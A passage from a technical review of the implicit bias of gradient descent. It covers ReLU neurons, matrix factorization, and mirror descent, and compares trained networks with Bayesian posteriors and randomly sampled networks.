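The number γ ≥ 0 varies from one dataset to the next. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for any s ≤ 0 and any γ. The shortest of these weight vectors has s = 0, and gradient flow from zero reaches it when γ = 0. When γ = 1, the flow ends with s between −0.045 and −0.035, and when γ = 5, with s between −0.22 and −0.20.

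The third example causes the difference. The first two examples initially push the second weight up, which makes the neuron active on the third example, where its output should be zero. Correcting this error pushes the third weight below zero. The second weight later falls, and once its sum with the third weight reaches zero, the neuron becomes inactive on the third example. The third weight then stops changing, while the second continues down to −1. A larger γ makes the correction stronger while it lasts.

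Suppose that, for some function R of the weights, gradient flow always ends at a minimum of R among the weights that fit the data. The datasets with γ = 0 and γ = 1 share the solutions (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0, so R must have the same value at both endpoints. Rotating or rescaling the data rotates or rescales the path in the same way, so R must take equal values at many other pairs of points, where one is the other plus a perpendicular step of a fixed relative length. R is also never lower farther along each step's direction. Together with chains of such pairs, this implies that R has the same value at every nonzero point.

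The theorem holds in three or more dimensions, for gradient flow that starts at zero and reaches zero loss. Vardi and Shamir assume that the ReLU has a positive slope at zero, since otherwise the neuron would never start learning. The theorem does not rule out a function that also depends on the data, but without further restrictions such a function need not explain anything, because one could define it for each dataset to be 0 at the endpoint of gradient flow and 1 everywhere else.

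With γ = 5, gradient flow on the neuron ends at a solution less than 0.1% longer than the shortest one. Vardi and Shamir also prove that the endpoint is never more than twice as far from the start as the nearest solution. Gradient flow on a single neuron never increases the distance to any solution w*, so the endpoint is no farther from w* than the start was, and the triangle inequality gives the factor of two. This bound holds for any activation function that never decreases.

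If the activation is strictly increasing, gradient flow that reaches zero loss ends at exactly the nearest solution. The leaky ReLU qualifies because it has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The ordinary ReLU is flat there, so inactive examples stop contributing to the gradient and the rule no longer holds exactly.

Vardi and Shamir reach a similar conclusion for a network with one hidden ReLU neuron, v·ReLU(w·x). When the weights start near zero, gradient flow keeps |v| and ‖w‖ almost equal. A function of the weights can express this preference for balance, but not any further preference among balanced weights. This result assumes that a pattern they observed in numerical runs persists as the starting weights shrink to zero.

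### Is rank the right measure?

Razin and Cohen propose that matrix factorization minimizes rank instead of a norm, and their theorem supports this when the determinant starts positive. Razin also reports that predictors of extremely low rank can fit standard image recognition datasets, which is further evidence that rank is a useful measure of simplicity. This would help explain why a bias towards low rank improves generalization, if such a bias operates in the networks people use.

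The proposal replaces norms with rank, which has to be measured continuously because every completion in the 2×2 example has rank exactly two. It also can't be an exact rule, because the negative start above ends at the completion with the highest effective rank, and the greedy search that approximates gradient flow from a small start can miss a rank-one solution. Vardi therefore describes the bias as a heuristic for minimizing rank, and notes that researchers know of no explicit function that matrix factorization minimizes.

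The evidence from ReLU networks is mixed. Vardi cites a result that gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks with squared error does not favor low-rank weight matrices, at least on small datasets. The cited work also found some tendency towards low rank in deep networks, but those were trained with the logistic loss or an explicit penalty on the weights.

### Functions set by the starting weights

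Some models do minimize an explicit function that one can write down before seeing the data. The clearest case is the diagonal network wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ², with every aᵢ and bᵢ starting at α. Vardi credits the general result to a 2020 paper by Blake Woodworth and colleagues. The formula wᵢ = 2α² sinh(c·xᵢ), which gives the endpoint for a single data point x, is also the condition for minimizing

R(w) = Σ [wᵢ·arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) − √(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) + 2α²]

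among the weights that fit the data. When the weights are small relative to α², R is nearly proportional to the squared Euclidean norm. When they are much larger, each term grows like |wᵢ| times a slowly changing logarithm, so R behaves like the ℓ₁ norm.

Between these extremes, R isn't a norm or even a quasi-norm. If it were, doubling the label would double the learned solution. With α = 1, x = (1, 2) and a label of 5, the network learns (0.92, 2.04). With a label of 10, it learns about (1.63, 4.19) instead of double the first solution, which is (1.84, 4.08).

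R can be used to make real predictions, because α and the parameterization determine it in advance. But R differs for each model and initialization, so it is not the universal norm originally envisioned. Vardi adds that in some linear networks the relative sizes of the initial weights matter, not only their overall scale. The training method can also change the outcome. If fresh random noise is added to the labels at each step, stochastic gradient descent on a diagonal network favors sparse solutions even when the initial weights are large.

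A norm can also describe what gradient descent learns when the data is restricted. Vardi describes a proof that, under certain conditions on the initialization, gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks minimizes the Euclidean norm of the weights when the training inputs are perpendicular to each other. This is compatible with Vardi and Shamir's theorem because the theorem only considers functions that work on every dataset.

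### Rewriting gradient flow as mirror descent

Mirror descent explains where functions like R come from. It uses a convex function ψ, called the potential, and applies each gradient step to the gradient of ψ instead of to the weights. In continuous time,

d/dt ∇ψ(w) = −∇L(w)

In a linear model, ∇L is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so ∇ψ(w) changes only within their span. If training starts at the minimum of ψ and fits the data, the endpoint therefore minimizes ψ among all solutions. Vardi explains that for other starting points, the endpoint is the solution with the smallest Bregman divergence (a measure of distance derived from ψ) from the start. Ordinary gradient flow is the case where ψ is half the squared Euclidean norm.

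The diagonal network is mirror descent in disguise. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to one wᵢ. Gradient flow gives daᵢ/dt = −2aᵢg and dbᵢ/dt = 2bᵢg, so the product aᵢbᵢ stays at α². It follows that aᵢ² + bᵢ² = √(wᵢ² + 4α⁴), and therefore

dwᵢ/dt = −4√(wᵢ² + 4α⁴)·g

Dividing by the square root turns the left side into the time derivative of ∂R/∂wᵢ = arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²). The potential is therefore R/4.

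Matrix factorization doesn't generally allow this rewriting. A balanced depth-two factorization whose product matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues is a counterexample. If a potential for the product matrix existed, its third derivatives would not depend on the order of differentiation. But at a diagonal matrix with entries p and q, differentiating once along the top-left entry and twice along the off-diagonal direction gives −1/(p(p + q)) in one order and −2/(p + q)² in another. These agree only when p = q, so no such potential exists.

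The obstacle arises because the eigenvectors rotate. In the commuting case, for which Gunasekar and colleagues proved their conjecture, the eigenvectors stay fixed and the problem does have a potential.

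## Does a Bayesian posterior over matrix factors favor the same matrices?

A Bayesian posterior over matrix factors does not, in general, favor the same matrices as gradient descent. A Gaussian prior on the factors gives extra probability to matrices near low rank, but it also penalizes large matrices. On the 2×2 problem where gradient flow can send the missing entry to infinity, the posterior is centered on the completion with the highest effective rank. Some researchers instead attribute the low-rank bias to volume in the space of matrices, measured with a geometry that comes from the factorization. That explanation works best for very deep factorizations that have a low-rank solution, and it fails on the same 2×2 problem.

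### The posterior mode

Bayesian matrix factorization puts a prior on the factors. In the simplest version, every entry of the factors A and B has an independent normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and each observed entry of AB includes normal noise with variance ν². The posterior mode minimizes

(squared error)/(2ν²) + (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/(2τ²)

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. Many pairs of factors give the same matrix, and the mode uses the pair with the smallest penalty. For a single positive number σ = ab, the penalty a² + b² is at least 2σ, with equality when a = b = √σ. For matrices, the smallest value of ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² is twice the nuclear norm of AB, and balanced factors attain it. The mode therefore minimizes the squared error plus a multiple of the nuclear norm.

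If we observe every entry, this penalty subtracts ν²/τ² from each singular value of the data, stopping at zero. With N factors, the smallest total squared norm of factors that multiply to a given matrix is N times the sum of σ^(2/N) over the matrix's singular values σ. Penalizing this sum favors low rank more strongly as N grows.

Variational Bayes shrinks singular values further. It replaces the exact posterior with the closest distribution in which A and B are independent. Shinichi Nakajima and Masashi Sugiyama analyzed this approximation for fully observed matrices. For a d×d matrix with the same prior on both factors, it changes a singular value m of the data to

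m − ν²/τ² − dν²/m

or to zero if this is negative. The last term doesn't depend on τ, so some shrinkage remains even under a nearly flat prior. It arises because both factors are uncertain. If B is uncertain, making A larger also makes the error in AB larger, so a component is worth keeping only if the data support it strongly enough.

For a 2×2 matrix with singular values 3 and 1, noise variance 0.5 and τ = 1, the posterior mode has singular values 2.5 and 0.5, while variational Bayes gives 2.17 and 0. The exact zero comes from the variational approximation. The exact posterior mean of a single product ab, for example, is positive whenever its noisy observation is positive.

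### Why low-rank matrices gain posterior mass

The exact posterior also favors low rank, because unusually many factor pairs have products close to a low-rank matrix. For 2×2 factors A and B, the pairs whose product AB is a given invertible matrix form a four-dimensional set, since A can be any invertible matrix and then determines B. The pairs whose product is zero include a five-dimensional set, in which B has rank one and A maps B's column space to zero.

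The learning coefficient measures this effect. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, define its local version using the volume V(ε) of weights near a minimum whose expected loss is within ε of that minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−ln ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called its multiplicity, and c is a constant. At an isolated minimum with positive curvature in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance ε shrinks. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that, with enough data, λ determines to leading order where the posterior concentrates.

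Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe calculated λ for products of two matrices in 2005, in work on reduced-rank regression. Hitchcock and Hoogland credit a 2024 paper by Aoyagi with extending such results to deep linear networks. For two 2×2 factors and a fully observed target, the values are:

| Rank of the target | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

At ε = 0.0001, the volume around the zero matrix is 1/√ε = 100 times the volume around an invertible matrix, up to a constant factor. The volume around a rank-one matrix is larger than around an invertible one by only a logarithmic factor. The product of two independent standard normal numbers illustrates how weak that factor is. The product is within 0.01 of zero with probability 3.6%, compared with 0.8% for a single standard normal number. Within 0.0001 of zero, the probabilities are 0.066% for the product and 0.008%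 for the single number. Reducing the tolerance a hundredfold raises the ratio only from about 4.6 to about 8.2.

The same weak effect appears in matrix completion. In the 2×2 example with three observed 1s and Gaussian priors on the factors, the posterior density of the missing entry diverges logarithmically at 1, the value that makes the matrix rank one. But the probability that the entry lies within a small distance δ of 1 is only proportional to δ ln(1/δ).

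### The posterior when no rank-one completion exists

Now return to the example with observed entries 1, 1 and 0:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | w | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Negating the first row and the second column flips the sign of w but leaves the observed entries unchanged, because each 1 changes sign either twice or not at all and the 0 stays 0. Negating the first row of the leftmost factor and the second column of the rightmost factor has the same effect, and it doesn't affect a Gaussian prior. The posterior of w is therefore symmetric around 0 at every depth, and its mean is 0. The posterior mode also has w = 0, because it minimizes the sum of σ^(2/N) over the two singular values. Their product is 1 for every completion, so the sum is smallest when both are 1, which happens at w = 0.

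At depth two, we can calculate the whole posterior. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rows of the left factor and b₁ and b₂ the columns of the right factor, with standard normal entries. Each entry of the product is an inner product:

a₁·b₂ = 1, a₂·b₁ = 1, a₂·b₂ = 0, w = a₁·b₁

The third equation makes a₂ and b₂ perpendicular. Call their lengths r and q. The other two observations fix the component of a₁ along b₂ at 1/q and the component of b₁ along a₂ at 1/r. The remaining components, x of a₁ along a₂ and y of b₁ along b₂, are still independent standard normal numbers. Therefore

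w = x/r + y/q

Given r and q, w is normal with mean zero, so its density is highest at 0, and averaging over r and q doesn't move the peak. In the posterior, r and q are independent, each with density proportional to (1/r)·e^(−(r² + 1/r²)/2). The standard deviation of w is 1.69, and about one posterior sample in 19,000 has |w| above 10.

Gradient flow from a balanced start with a positive determinant makes |w| grow without limit, so it doesn't produce a typical posterior sample, the posterior mean or the posterior mode. The same sign flip maps each gradient flow path to another, so if one start sends w to infinity, its mirror image sends w to minus infinity. The average of w over such a pair of runs stays at 0 throughout training, which matches the posterior mean, although w doesn't approach 0 in either run.

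The scale of the prior makes the disagreement clearer. As τ shrinks, the posterior concentrates at w = 0:

| Prior standard deviation τ | Posterior standard deviation of w |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.0014 |

Reducing the scale of the starting weights has no such effect on gradient flow.

A Gaussian prior gives balanced starts probability zero, and independent Gaussian factors with a small enough scale usually lead to a finite endpoint. But shrinking the weights further doesn't move that endpoint towards 0, because it depends on the ratios of the weights. One of the tiny starts with a negative determinant ended at w ≈ 0.036, which is about 25 posterior standard deviations from the center when τ = 0.001.

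### A geometry that comes from the factors

Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, propose that gradient flow from small weights favors low-rank matrices because these matrices occupy regions of high volume. They measure this volume in the space of product matrices, without a Gaussian prior on the factors.

Their measure of volume comes from how gradient flow moves the product matrix when the factors are balanced. Split the gradient with respect to the product matrix into components uₖvₗᵀ, where uₖ and vₗ are left and right singular vectors. Gradient flow multiplies each component by

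(σₖ² − σₗ²)/(σₖ^(2/N) − σₗ^(2/N)) when k ≠ l

Nσₖ^(2−2/N) when k = l

The second line is the factor that makes small singular values grow slowly. Cohen and colleagues use a metric, a rule for measuring distances between matrices, under which the flow is ordinary steepest descent. This metric divides a change in the entries along each direction by the square root of that direction's multiplier, so the same change is longer in a direction with a smaller multiplier. The volume density is therefore 1 divided by the square root of the product of all d² multipliers.

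Suppose the smallest singular value σ goes to zero while the others stay fixed and positive. Its own multiplier contributes

1/√(Nσ^(2−2/N)), which is proportional to σ^(−(1−1/N))

As a singular value σ approaches zero, the multipliers that pair it with other singular values approach positive constants. The density therefore rises like σ^(−1/2) at depth two and σ^(−2/3) at depth three, and the exponent approaches −1 as depth increases. Menon and Yu restate the volume formula with the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make the density fall to zero. However, the multipliers listed in their paper imply the negative exponent, as does the original formula of Cohen and colleagues.

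### Experiments on volume

Cohen and colleagues simulated gradient flow on several completion problems. In one, they observed only the diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix, about 0.59 and 1.45. The rank-one completions form a hyperbola in the plane of the two missing entries. They ran about 3,000 simulations at each of depths 5, 10, 20 and infinity (the limiting form of the flow). The endpoints clustered near the hyperbola, especially at its corners, where the volume density rises fastest. Another problem had three observed entries and a single rank-deficient completion, and all 1,000 runs at infinite depth converged to that completion.

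A preference for low rank would explain these results as well as a preference for high volume would. To separate the two, Cohen and colleagues constructed a 3×3 problem with three missing entries, a two-parameter family of rank-two completions, and no completion of lower rank. Most of 500 runs ended near the same rank-two completion. The estimated volume around that matrix was higher than around any of 24 randomly chosen rank-two completions, often by orders of magnitude.

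However, Cohen and colleagues drew two of the missing entries in the comparison matrices from a distribution with a standard deviation of 10, while all three missing entries in the matrix near the cluster are below 2 in absolute value. The density falls as the larger singular values grow, so a preference for small matrices could produce the same ranking. They also acknowledge that other completions might have even more volume around them.

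A further experiment, again on the problem with an observed diagonal, has the same ambiguity. Training started from rank-one matrices, which stay rank one throughout, so effective rank is 1 for every completion and can't predict the endpoint. At depth 20, the 1,072 endpoints clustered near the completions whose single nonzero singular value is smallest, about 2.03, where the volume density is highest. These completions also have the smallest nuclear norm of any rank-one completion, so volume isn't needed to explain the result.

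A high density also doesn't guarantee that most of the volume is nearby. With three observed 1s and a missing entry w, the density at depth two is proportional to

1/(√|w − 1| × nuclear norm)

The volume density is infinite at the rank-one completion, w = 1, but the total volume is finite, and only about 4% of it lies within 0.01 of w = 1. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization still converges to w = 1. At infinite depth, the density's exponent is −1, so every interval around w = 1 has infinite volume. The argument from volume is therefore much stronger for very deep factorizations than for shallow ones.

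### The volume of factorizations of one matrix

Menon and Yu define an entropy that measures something different. They fix one product matrix and take the logarithm of the volume of its balanced factorizations. Their formula is

S = constant + ½ Σ ln[(σᵢ² − σⱼ²)/(σᵢ^(2/N) − σⱼ^(2/N))]

where the sum runs over pairs of singular values. For a 2×2 matrix at depth two, the fraction simplifies to σ₁ + σ₂, so the volume of factorizations is proportional to the square root of the nuclear norm.

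Rotating the columns of A and the rows of B together leaves AB unchanged and traces a circle in weight space. The circle's radius is √(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), which equals √2 times the square root of the nuclear norm of AB when the factors are balanced.

Contreras, Nahas and Kotwal (2026) rewrite each fraction as a sum of positive terms that increase with both singular values (*On the Entropy Formula for Real, Complex, and Quaternionic Deep Linear Networks*). Lowering one singular value while holding the others fixed therefore lowers the entropy, whereas the density over matrices rises as a singular value goes to zero.

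Menon and Yu connect entropy to training by adding small random motion among the balanced factorizations of each matrix. This changes the function that the product matrix descends from the loss E to the free energy

F = E − S/β

where a larger β means less noise. They conjecture that in problems with many solutions, such as matrix completion, the solutions that gradient descent finds are the limits of the minimizers of F as β goes to infinity.

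Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025), in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, solved a simpler case, in which the loss is a convex function of the singular values that doesn't depend on their order. The free energy then has a minimizer whose singular values are all equal, which gives it the highest possible effective rank. For example, if the loss is half the sum of the squared singular values, a 2×2 matrix at depth two has both singular values equal to 1/(2√β). They point out that matrix completion doesn't have such a loss, and they leave that case open.

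The 2×2 examples are a problem for the conjecture. Changing the missing entry w of an exact completion keeps the loss at zero, but the entropy grows without limit as w goes to infinity, so the free energy has no minimizer, however small the noise. With three observed 1s at depth two, the entropy is lowest at w = 1, because that completion has the smallest nuclear norm. Yet gradient flow from a vanishingly small start finds this same completion. The conjecture would at least need a limit on the size of the matrices, and even then the entropy would favor other completions over the rank-one solution.

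### Comparing the volumes where gradient flow diverges

In the example with observed entries 1, 1 and 0, both singular values are positive and their product is 1, so no completion produces an infinite density. At depth two, the density over matrices is

1/(2(σ₁ + σ₂)) = 1/(2√(w² + 4))

The table compares it with the other quantities, setting each to 1 at w = 0.

| Missing entry w | Posterior density, Gaussian factors with τ = 1, depth two | Volume of factorizations, depth two | Density over matrices, depth two | Density over matrices, depth three |
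|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 2.26 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 100 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 7.07 | 0.020 | 0.0064 |

The density over matrices peaks at w = 0 at both depths, but at depth two its tails fall like 1/|w|. The total volume therefore diverges logarithmically, and any bounded interval holds a negligible share of it. The divergence is so slow that about a third of the volume with |w| below 1,000 has |w| below 10. In this weak sense, volume at depth two is compatible with a missing entry that goes to infinity.

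At depth three, the density falls like |w|^(−4/3) and has a finite integral. Half of the volume has |w| below about 10.4, and about 24% has |w| above 100. At infinite depth, half has |w| below about 3.6. Greater depth therefore moves volume towards w = 0, whereas in Razin and Cohen's experiments it made the missing entry grow more.

The result changes again if we count balanced weight settings instead of matrices. The volume of weight settings near a completion is the density over matrices times the volume of factorizations. Contreras and colleagues prove an identity which implies that, among completions with the same determinant, the density is inversely proportional to the square of the volume of factorizations, so the product of the two is proportional to the square root of the density. At depth three this product falls only like |w|^(−2/3), and its integral over w diverges at every finite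 depth. So whether most of the volume lies at bounded values of w or at arbitrarily large ones depends on what we count.

The outcome of gradient flow from a balanced start depends on the sign of the starting determinant, but none of these volumes depends on where training starts.

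## Would drawing weights at random recover the matrix as well as gradient descent does?

The answer depends on the shape of the factorization and the scale of the weights. Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check learns nothing beyond the measurements in a very wide factorization, and that it recovers a rank-one matrix almost perfectly in a very deep one. At depth two, gradient descent recovers the matrix at any width, but it starts from much smaller weights than Guess and Check draws. Much of the difference would probably disappear if gradient descent's initial weights came from the same distribution as Guess and Check's.

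### The task and the priors

The task is matrix sensing. An unknown m×m′ matrix W* has low rank r, and the learner sees n measurements yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W*⟩. The matrices Aᵢ are known, and ⟨A, W⟩ means multiplying the corresponding entries of A and W and adding up the results. The learned matrix W is a product of d factors, possibly with an activation function between them. The width k is the inner dimension of the factors, and it is large enough for W to have any rank. The training loss is the average squared error on the measurements:

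(1/n) Σ (⟨Aᵢ, W⟩ − yᵢ)²

A matrix that fits the measurements exactly also gives the correct measurement for any weighted sum of the Aᵢ, so the generalization loss uses only matrices perpendicular to every Aᵢ. It is the average squared error over an orthonormal basis of those matrices. In the 2×2 example with three observed 1s, it is the squared error on the missing entry.

The recovery theorems require the restricted isometry property. The measurements have this property of order ρ, with a constant δ between 0 and 1, if every matrix W of rank at most ρ satisfies

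(1 − δ)‖W‖² ≤ Σ ⟨Aᵢ, W⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖W‖²

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. Two matrices of rank r differ by a matrix of rank at most 2r, so under the property of order 2r they can't have the same measurements unless they are equal.

The standard prior draws every weight independently from a symmetric distribution with mean zero, such as a Gaussian, and divides each weight by the square root of the number of columns in its factor. This keeps the size of W steady as the width grows. A normalized version also rescales the factors so that W has norm 1.

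### Very wide factorizations

At depth two, each entry of W is a sum of k independent random terms, so it becomes Gaussian as k grows. The entries also become independent of each other, so in the limit knowing some doesn't help predict the others, and any preference for low rank disappears. In a rank-one matrix, by contrast, W₁₁W₂₂ = W₁₂W₂₁, so three of these entries normally determine the fourth, and the product of all four is never negative. When the random weights are scaled so that each entry of W has variance 1, that product averages 1/k, which is 0.5 at width 2 and 0.01 at width 100.

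The same argument applies when a measurement mixes many entries. When all the entries are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the components of W along perpendicular directions are independent too. The training loss depends only on the components along the Aᵢ, and the generalization loss only on the components perpendicular to them. Conditioning on a low training loss therefore doesn't change the probability of a low generalization loss.

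Alexander and colleagues prove that, for any fixed depth and training threshold, the posterior probability that the generalization loss is below a given level converges to its prior probability as the width goes to infinity. In that limit, Guess and Check does no better than a single untrained draw. For Gaussian priors, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The result requires an antisymmetric activation, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), as for linear and tanh activations. With other activations, the columns of W can stay correlated however wide the factors are.

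For linear activations, *The Product of Gaussian Matrices is Close to Gaussian* (Li and Woodruff, 2021) shows that the probability of any event under the distribution of W differs from its probability under a matrix of independent Gaussians by at most C(d − 1)√(mm′/k), for some constant C. This bound shrinks with width but grows with depth, so a deeper factorization may have to be wider before it behaves like a Gaussian matrix.

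The width theorem doesn't specify what width is sufficient. Its finite-width bound applies only when the width k exceeds (c/P)², where c is an unspecified constant and P is the probability that a Gaussian matrix meets the training threshold. If one Gaussian matrix in a million meets the threshold, the width must exceed 10¹² times c². A lower threshold makes P smaller and the required width larger. The theorem therefore leaves open whether, at every width, a low enough threshold would make Guess and Check generalize well.

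Alexander and colleagues rule this out for all thresholds at once when the matrices are square, the activation is linear, the depth is two, the prior is Gaussian and the target is zero. Even when every measurement is almost exactly zero, Guess and Check with a wide factorization doesn't recover the zeros in the rest of the matrix. The proof doesn't cover nonzero targets, though the mechanism gives no obvious reason for them to behave differently.

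### The guarantee for gradient descent

Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023) prove in *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* that gradient descent recovers the matrix for linear factorizations of depth two. Both factors start with independent Gaussian entries multiplied by a number α. The measurements must satisfy the restricted isometry property of order 2r + 1 with a small enough δ, and α and the learning rate must also be small enough. After a specified number of steps, the relative error is then at most proportional to α^(3/5), with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Making α ten times smaller reduces this bound to about a quarter.

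The number of Gaussian measurements required is proportional to κ⁶r²(m + m′), where κ is the ratio of the target's largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one. This number doesn't depend on the width, so the guarantee covers factorizations with far more weights than measurements. Gradient descent succeeds because small initial weights let the strongest components grow first. Much of the proof concerns the imbalance between the two factors. When every entry is observed, the imbalance stays nearly constant, but with limited measurements it grows early in training and then levels off.

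Alexander and colleagues combine this guarantee with the width theorem and conclude that gradient descent is provably better than Guess and Check in some cases. As far as they know, theirs is the first such proof. But the guarantee requires the initial weights to shrink quickly as the width k grows. Their variance before the standard scaling must be at most of order k^(−27/2), so doubling the width requires a variance about 11,600 times smaller. The width theorem keeps this variance fixed.

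### Very deep factorizations

Multiplying many random matrices produces a matrix close to rank one, because each factor stretches some directions more than others and the differences compound. A k×k matrix of standard normal numbers multiplies the length of a given vector by the length of a random k-dimensional normal vector. For a second vector perpendicular to the first, the corresponding factor for the part of its image perpendicular to the first image is the length of a random (k − 1)-dimensional normal vector, which is typically a little shorter.

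At width five, the average difference between the logarithms of these lengths is 0.14, so each factor typically shrinks the ratio of the second singular value to the first by about 13%. Shrinking the ratio a hundredfold takes about 33 factors. At width 100, it takes about 900 factors because the two lengths are almost the same. *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (2015) adds that the growth rates are random, but their fluctuations shrink like one over the square root of the number of factors.

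The depth theorem uses precise bounds on these growth rates from *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (Hanin and Paouris, 2020). The probability that the product of the middle factors is not close to rank one falls exponentially with depth. The first or last factor could still nearly cancel the dominant direction, but the proof bounds the probability of this by a multiple of 1/d.

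If a draw is nearly rank one and fits the measurements of a rank-one target, the difference between the draw and the target is close to a matrix of rank at most two, and the measurements of that difference are all small. The restricted isometry property of order two implies that the difference itself is small, so the draw is close to the target. Alexander and colleagues conclude that Guess and Check reaches a generalization loss below a constant times the training threshold, except with a probability of order 1/d.

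This theorem requires a linear activation, a target of rank one and norm one, and the normalized Gaussian prior. The prior therefore has the target's norm built in, and in very deep networks nearly all of its probability lies close to rank-one matrices. The same prior would almost never produce a matrix close to a given rank-two target. The theorem shows that random sampling can work when the architecture already favors the right answer, but not that depth helps on every target. Gradient descent has no matching guarantee here, because the one from Soltanolkotabi and colleagues covers only depth two.

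### Experiments on 5×5 matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both trends on random 5×5 targets with rank and norm one, using 15 random measurements. They ran eight trials for each setting, with linear, tanh and Leaky ReLU activations.

| | Varying the width | Varying the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | 2 to 10 |
| Width | varied | 5 |
| Guess and Check prior | Gaussian, standard scaling | Gaussian, normalized |
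| Training threshold | 0.02 | 0.0035 |
| Draws per trial | 100 million | 1 billion |

As the width increased, the generalization loss of Guess and Check rose to the level of untrained draws. Gradient descent generalized well at every width, although less well with Leaky ReLU than with the other two activations. As the depth increased, Guess and Check improved and approached gradient descent. These trends also appeared with Leaky ReLU, which suggests that they don't depend on an antisymmetric activation. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that Guess and Check took too many draws to fit the data.

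The improvement with depth began well before the products could be nearly rank one. At depth ten, the eight square factors in the middle typically reduce the ratio of the second singular value to the first only about threefold. The theorem's limit therefore can't fully explain these results, and a moderate preference for low rank already seems to help.

The trends also appeared with momentum, with uniform priors, and when each measurement revealed a single matrix entry. Guess and Check improved with depth even without normalization. In the experiments with rank-two targets, which used 22 measurements, gradient descent did worse at larger depths. With linear and tanh activations, training found matrices of lower effective rank than the target, which could fit the data because there were so few measurements.

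In the width experiments, an untrained draw with a linear activation has an expected generalization loss of 0.24. The zero matrix would have a loss of only 0.04, because the prior produces matrices much larger than the target. The zero matrix's training loss would also average 0.04, only twice the 0.02 threshold for fitting the data, so a draw could meet the threshold while still making substantial errors on the measurements. Gradient descent ran for a fixed 100,000 steps instead of stopping at this threshold. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how Guess and Check performs when the fit is nearly exact.

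There were also too few measurements for either recovery theorem to apply. For any 15 measurements of a 5×5 matrix, some nonzero matrix of rank two or less measures zero on all of them, so the restricted isometry property of order two fails. (There are generally 175 such complex matrices, up to scale. The non-real ones come in pairs and 175 is odd, so at least one is real.) The target is still normally the only rank-one matrix that fits the measurements, so recovery remains possible. Using more measurements would have made Guess and Check much slower.

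### Using the same scale for both methods

In the width experiments, gradient descent started from weights scaled down by a factor of 1,000, while Guess and Check drew weights from the full-size prior. At depth two, the initial product for gradient descent is more than a million times smaller than the product from a typical Guess and Check draw. The comparison therefore changes both the search method and the scale of the weights.

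Gradient descent would lose its advantage in a very wide linear factorization if it started from full-size weights. Training would be in the lazy regime, so the unmeasured components of the matrix would stay close to their random starting values. The matrix entries start as independent Gaussians, so the result would be close to a posterior sample, as in linear regression, and its expected generalization loss would match that of Guess and Check.

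The effect of giving Guess and Check a small prior depends on the width. At a fixed width, as the prior and the threshold shrink, the posterior concentrates on the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. With enough measurements, this solution is the target. If the width goes to infinity first, W becomes Gaussian, and shrinking the prior then leads to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. This solution doesn't recover the matrix because it sets all the unmeasured components to zero, though its average generalization loss in the 5×5 experiments would be 0.04, much better than 0.24.

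A rough calculation shows which of these outcomes to expect when the prior shrinks as the width grows. Let ν be the variance of the weights before the standard scaling. The most likely factors of a matrix W have a log density lower than that of zero weights by √(m′k)/ν times the nuclear norm of W. The volume of factor pairs that produce W also changes the log density of W, by an amount roughly proportional to k. The nuclear-norm term dominates when ν is much smaller than 1/√k. The gradient descent guarantee uses initial weights with ν of order k^(−27/2), which is far below this level. Guess and Check should therefore also recover the target if its prior is that initial distribution and its threshold is low enough.

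The width theorem refutes the volume hypothesis for priors of standard size, but it doesn't show that good generalization requires gradient-based search. At depth two, a prior with a small enough scale may in principle be sufficient. Nobody could run this version of Guess and Check, though, because at width five, scaling Gaussian weights down by 1,000 makes the density at the target's most likely factors about e^5,000,000 times lower than at zero.

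Gradient descent and Guess and Check can still give different results when both use small weights, if there are too few measurements for the minimum nuclear norm to identify the target. An example is the 2×2 problem with observed entries 1, 1 and 0.

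## Do randomly sampled neural networks generalize as well as trained ones?

On very small training sets, randomly sampled networks generalize worse than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from starting weights of a sensible size. SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Sampled networks that fit a few images by luck still do much better than chance on new images. The accuracy gap between sampled and trained networks mostly shrinks as the training set grows, but experiments give different results on whether it closes.

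Training and random sampling can be equally accurate but learn different functions, or learn the same functions with different probabilities. Suppose each method mislabels one of 100 test images. If training always mislabels image 7 and random sampling always mislabels image 12, they never learn the same function. Or both might mislabel image 7 on some runs and image 12 on others, but with very different probabilities. Training produces posterior samples only if it learns the same functions with the same probabilities, and most of the experiments compare only accuracy.

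### How often training finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the probability that training finds a given function with the probability that random sampling does. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to every image in a small test set. In their main experiment, a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. With 10,000 training images and 100 test images, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible functions that fit the training data. They trained the network a million times from random starts, stopped each run after the first epoch without training errors, and counted how often each function came up.

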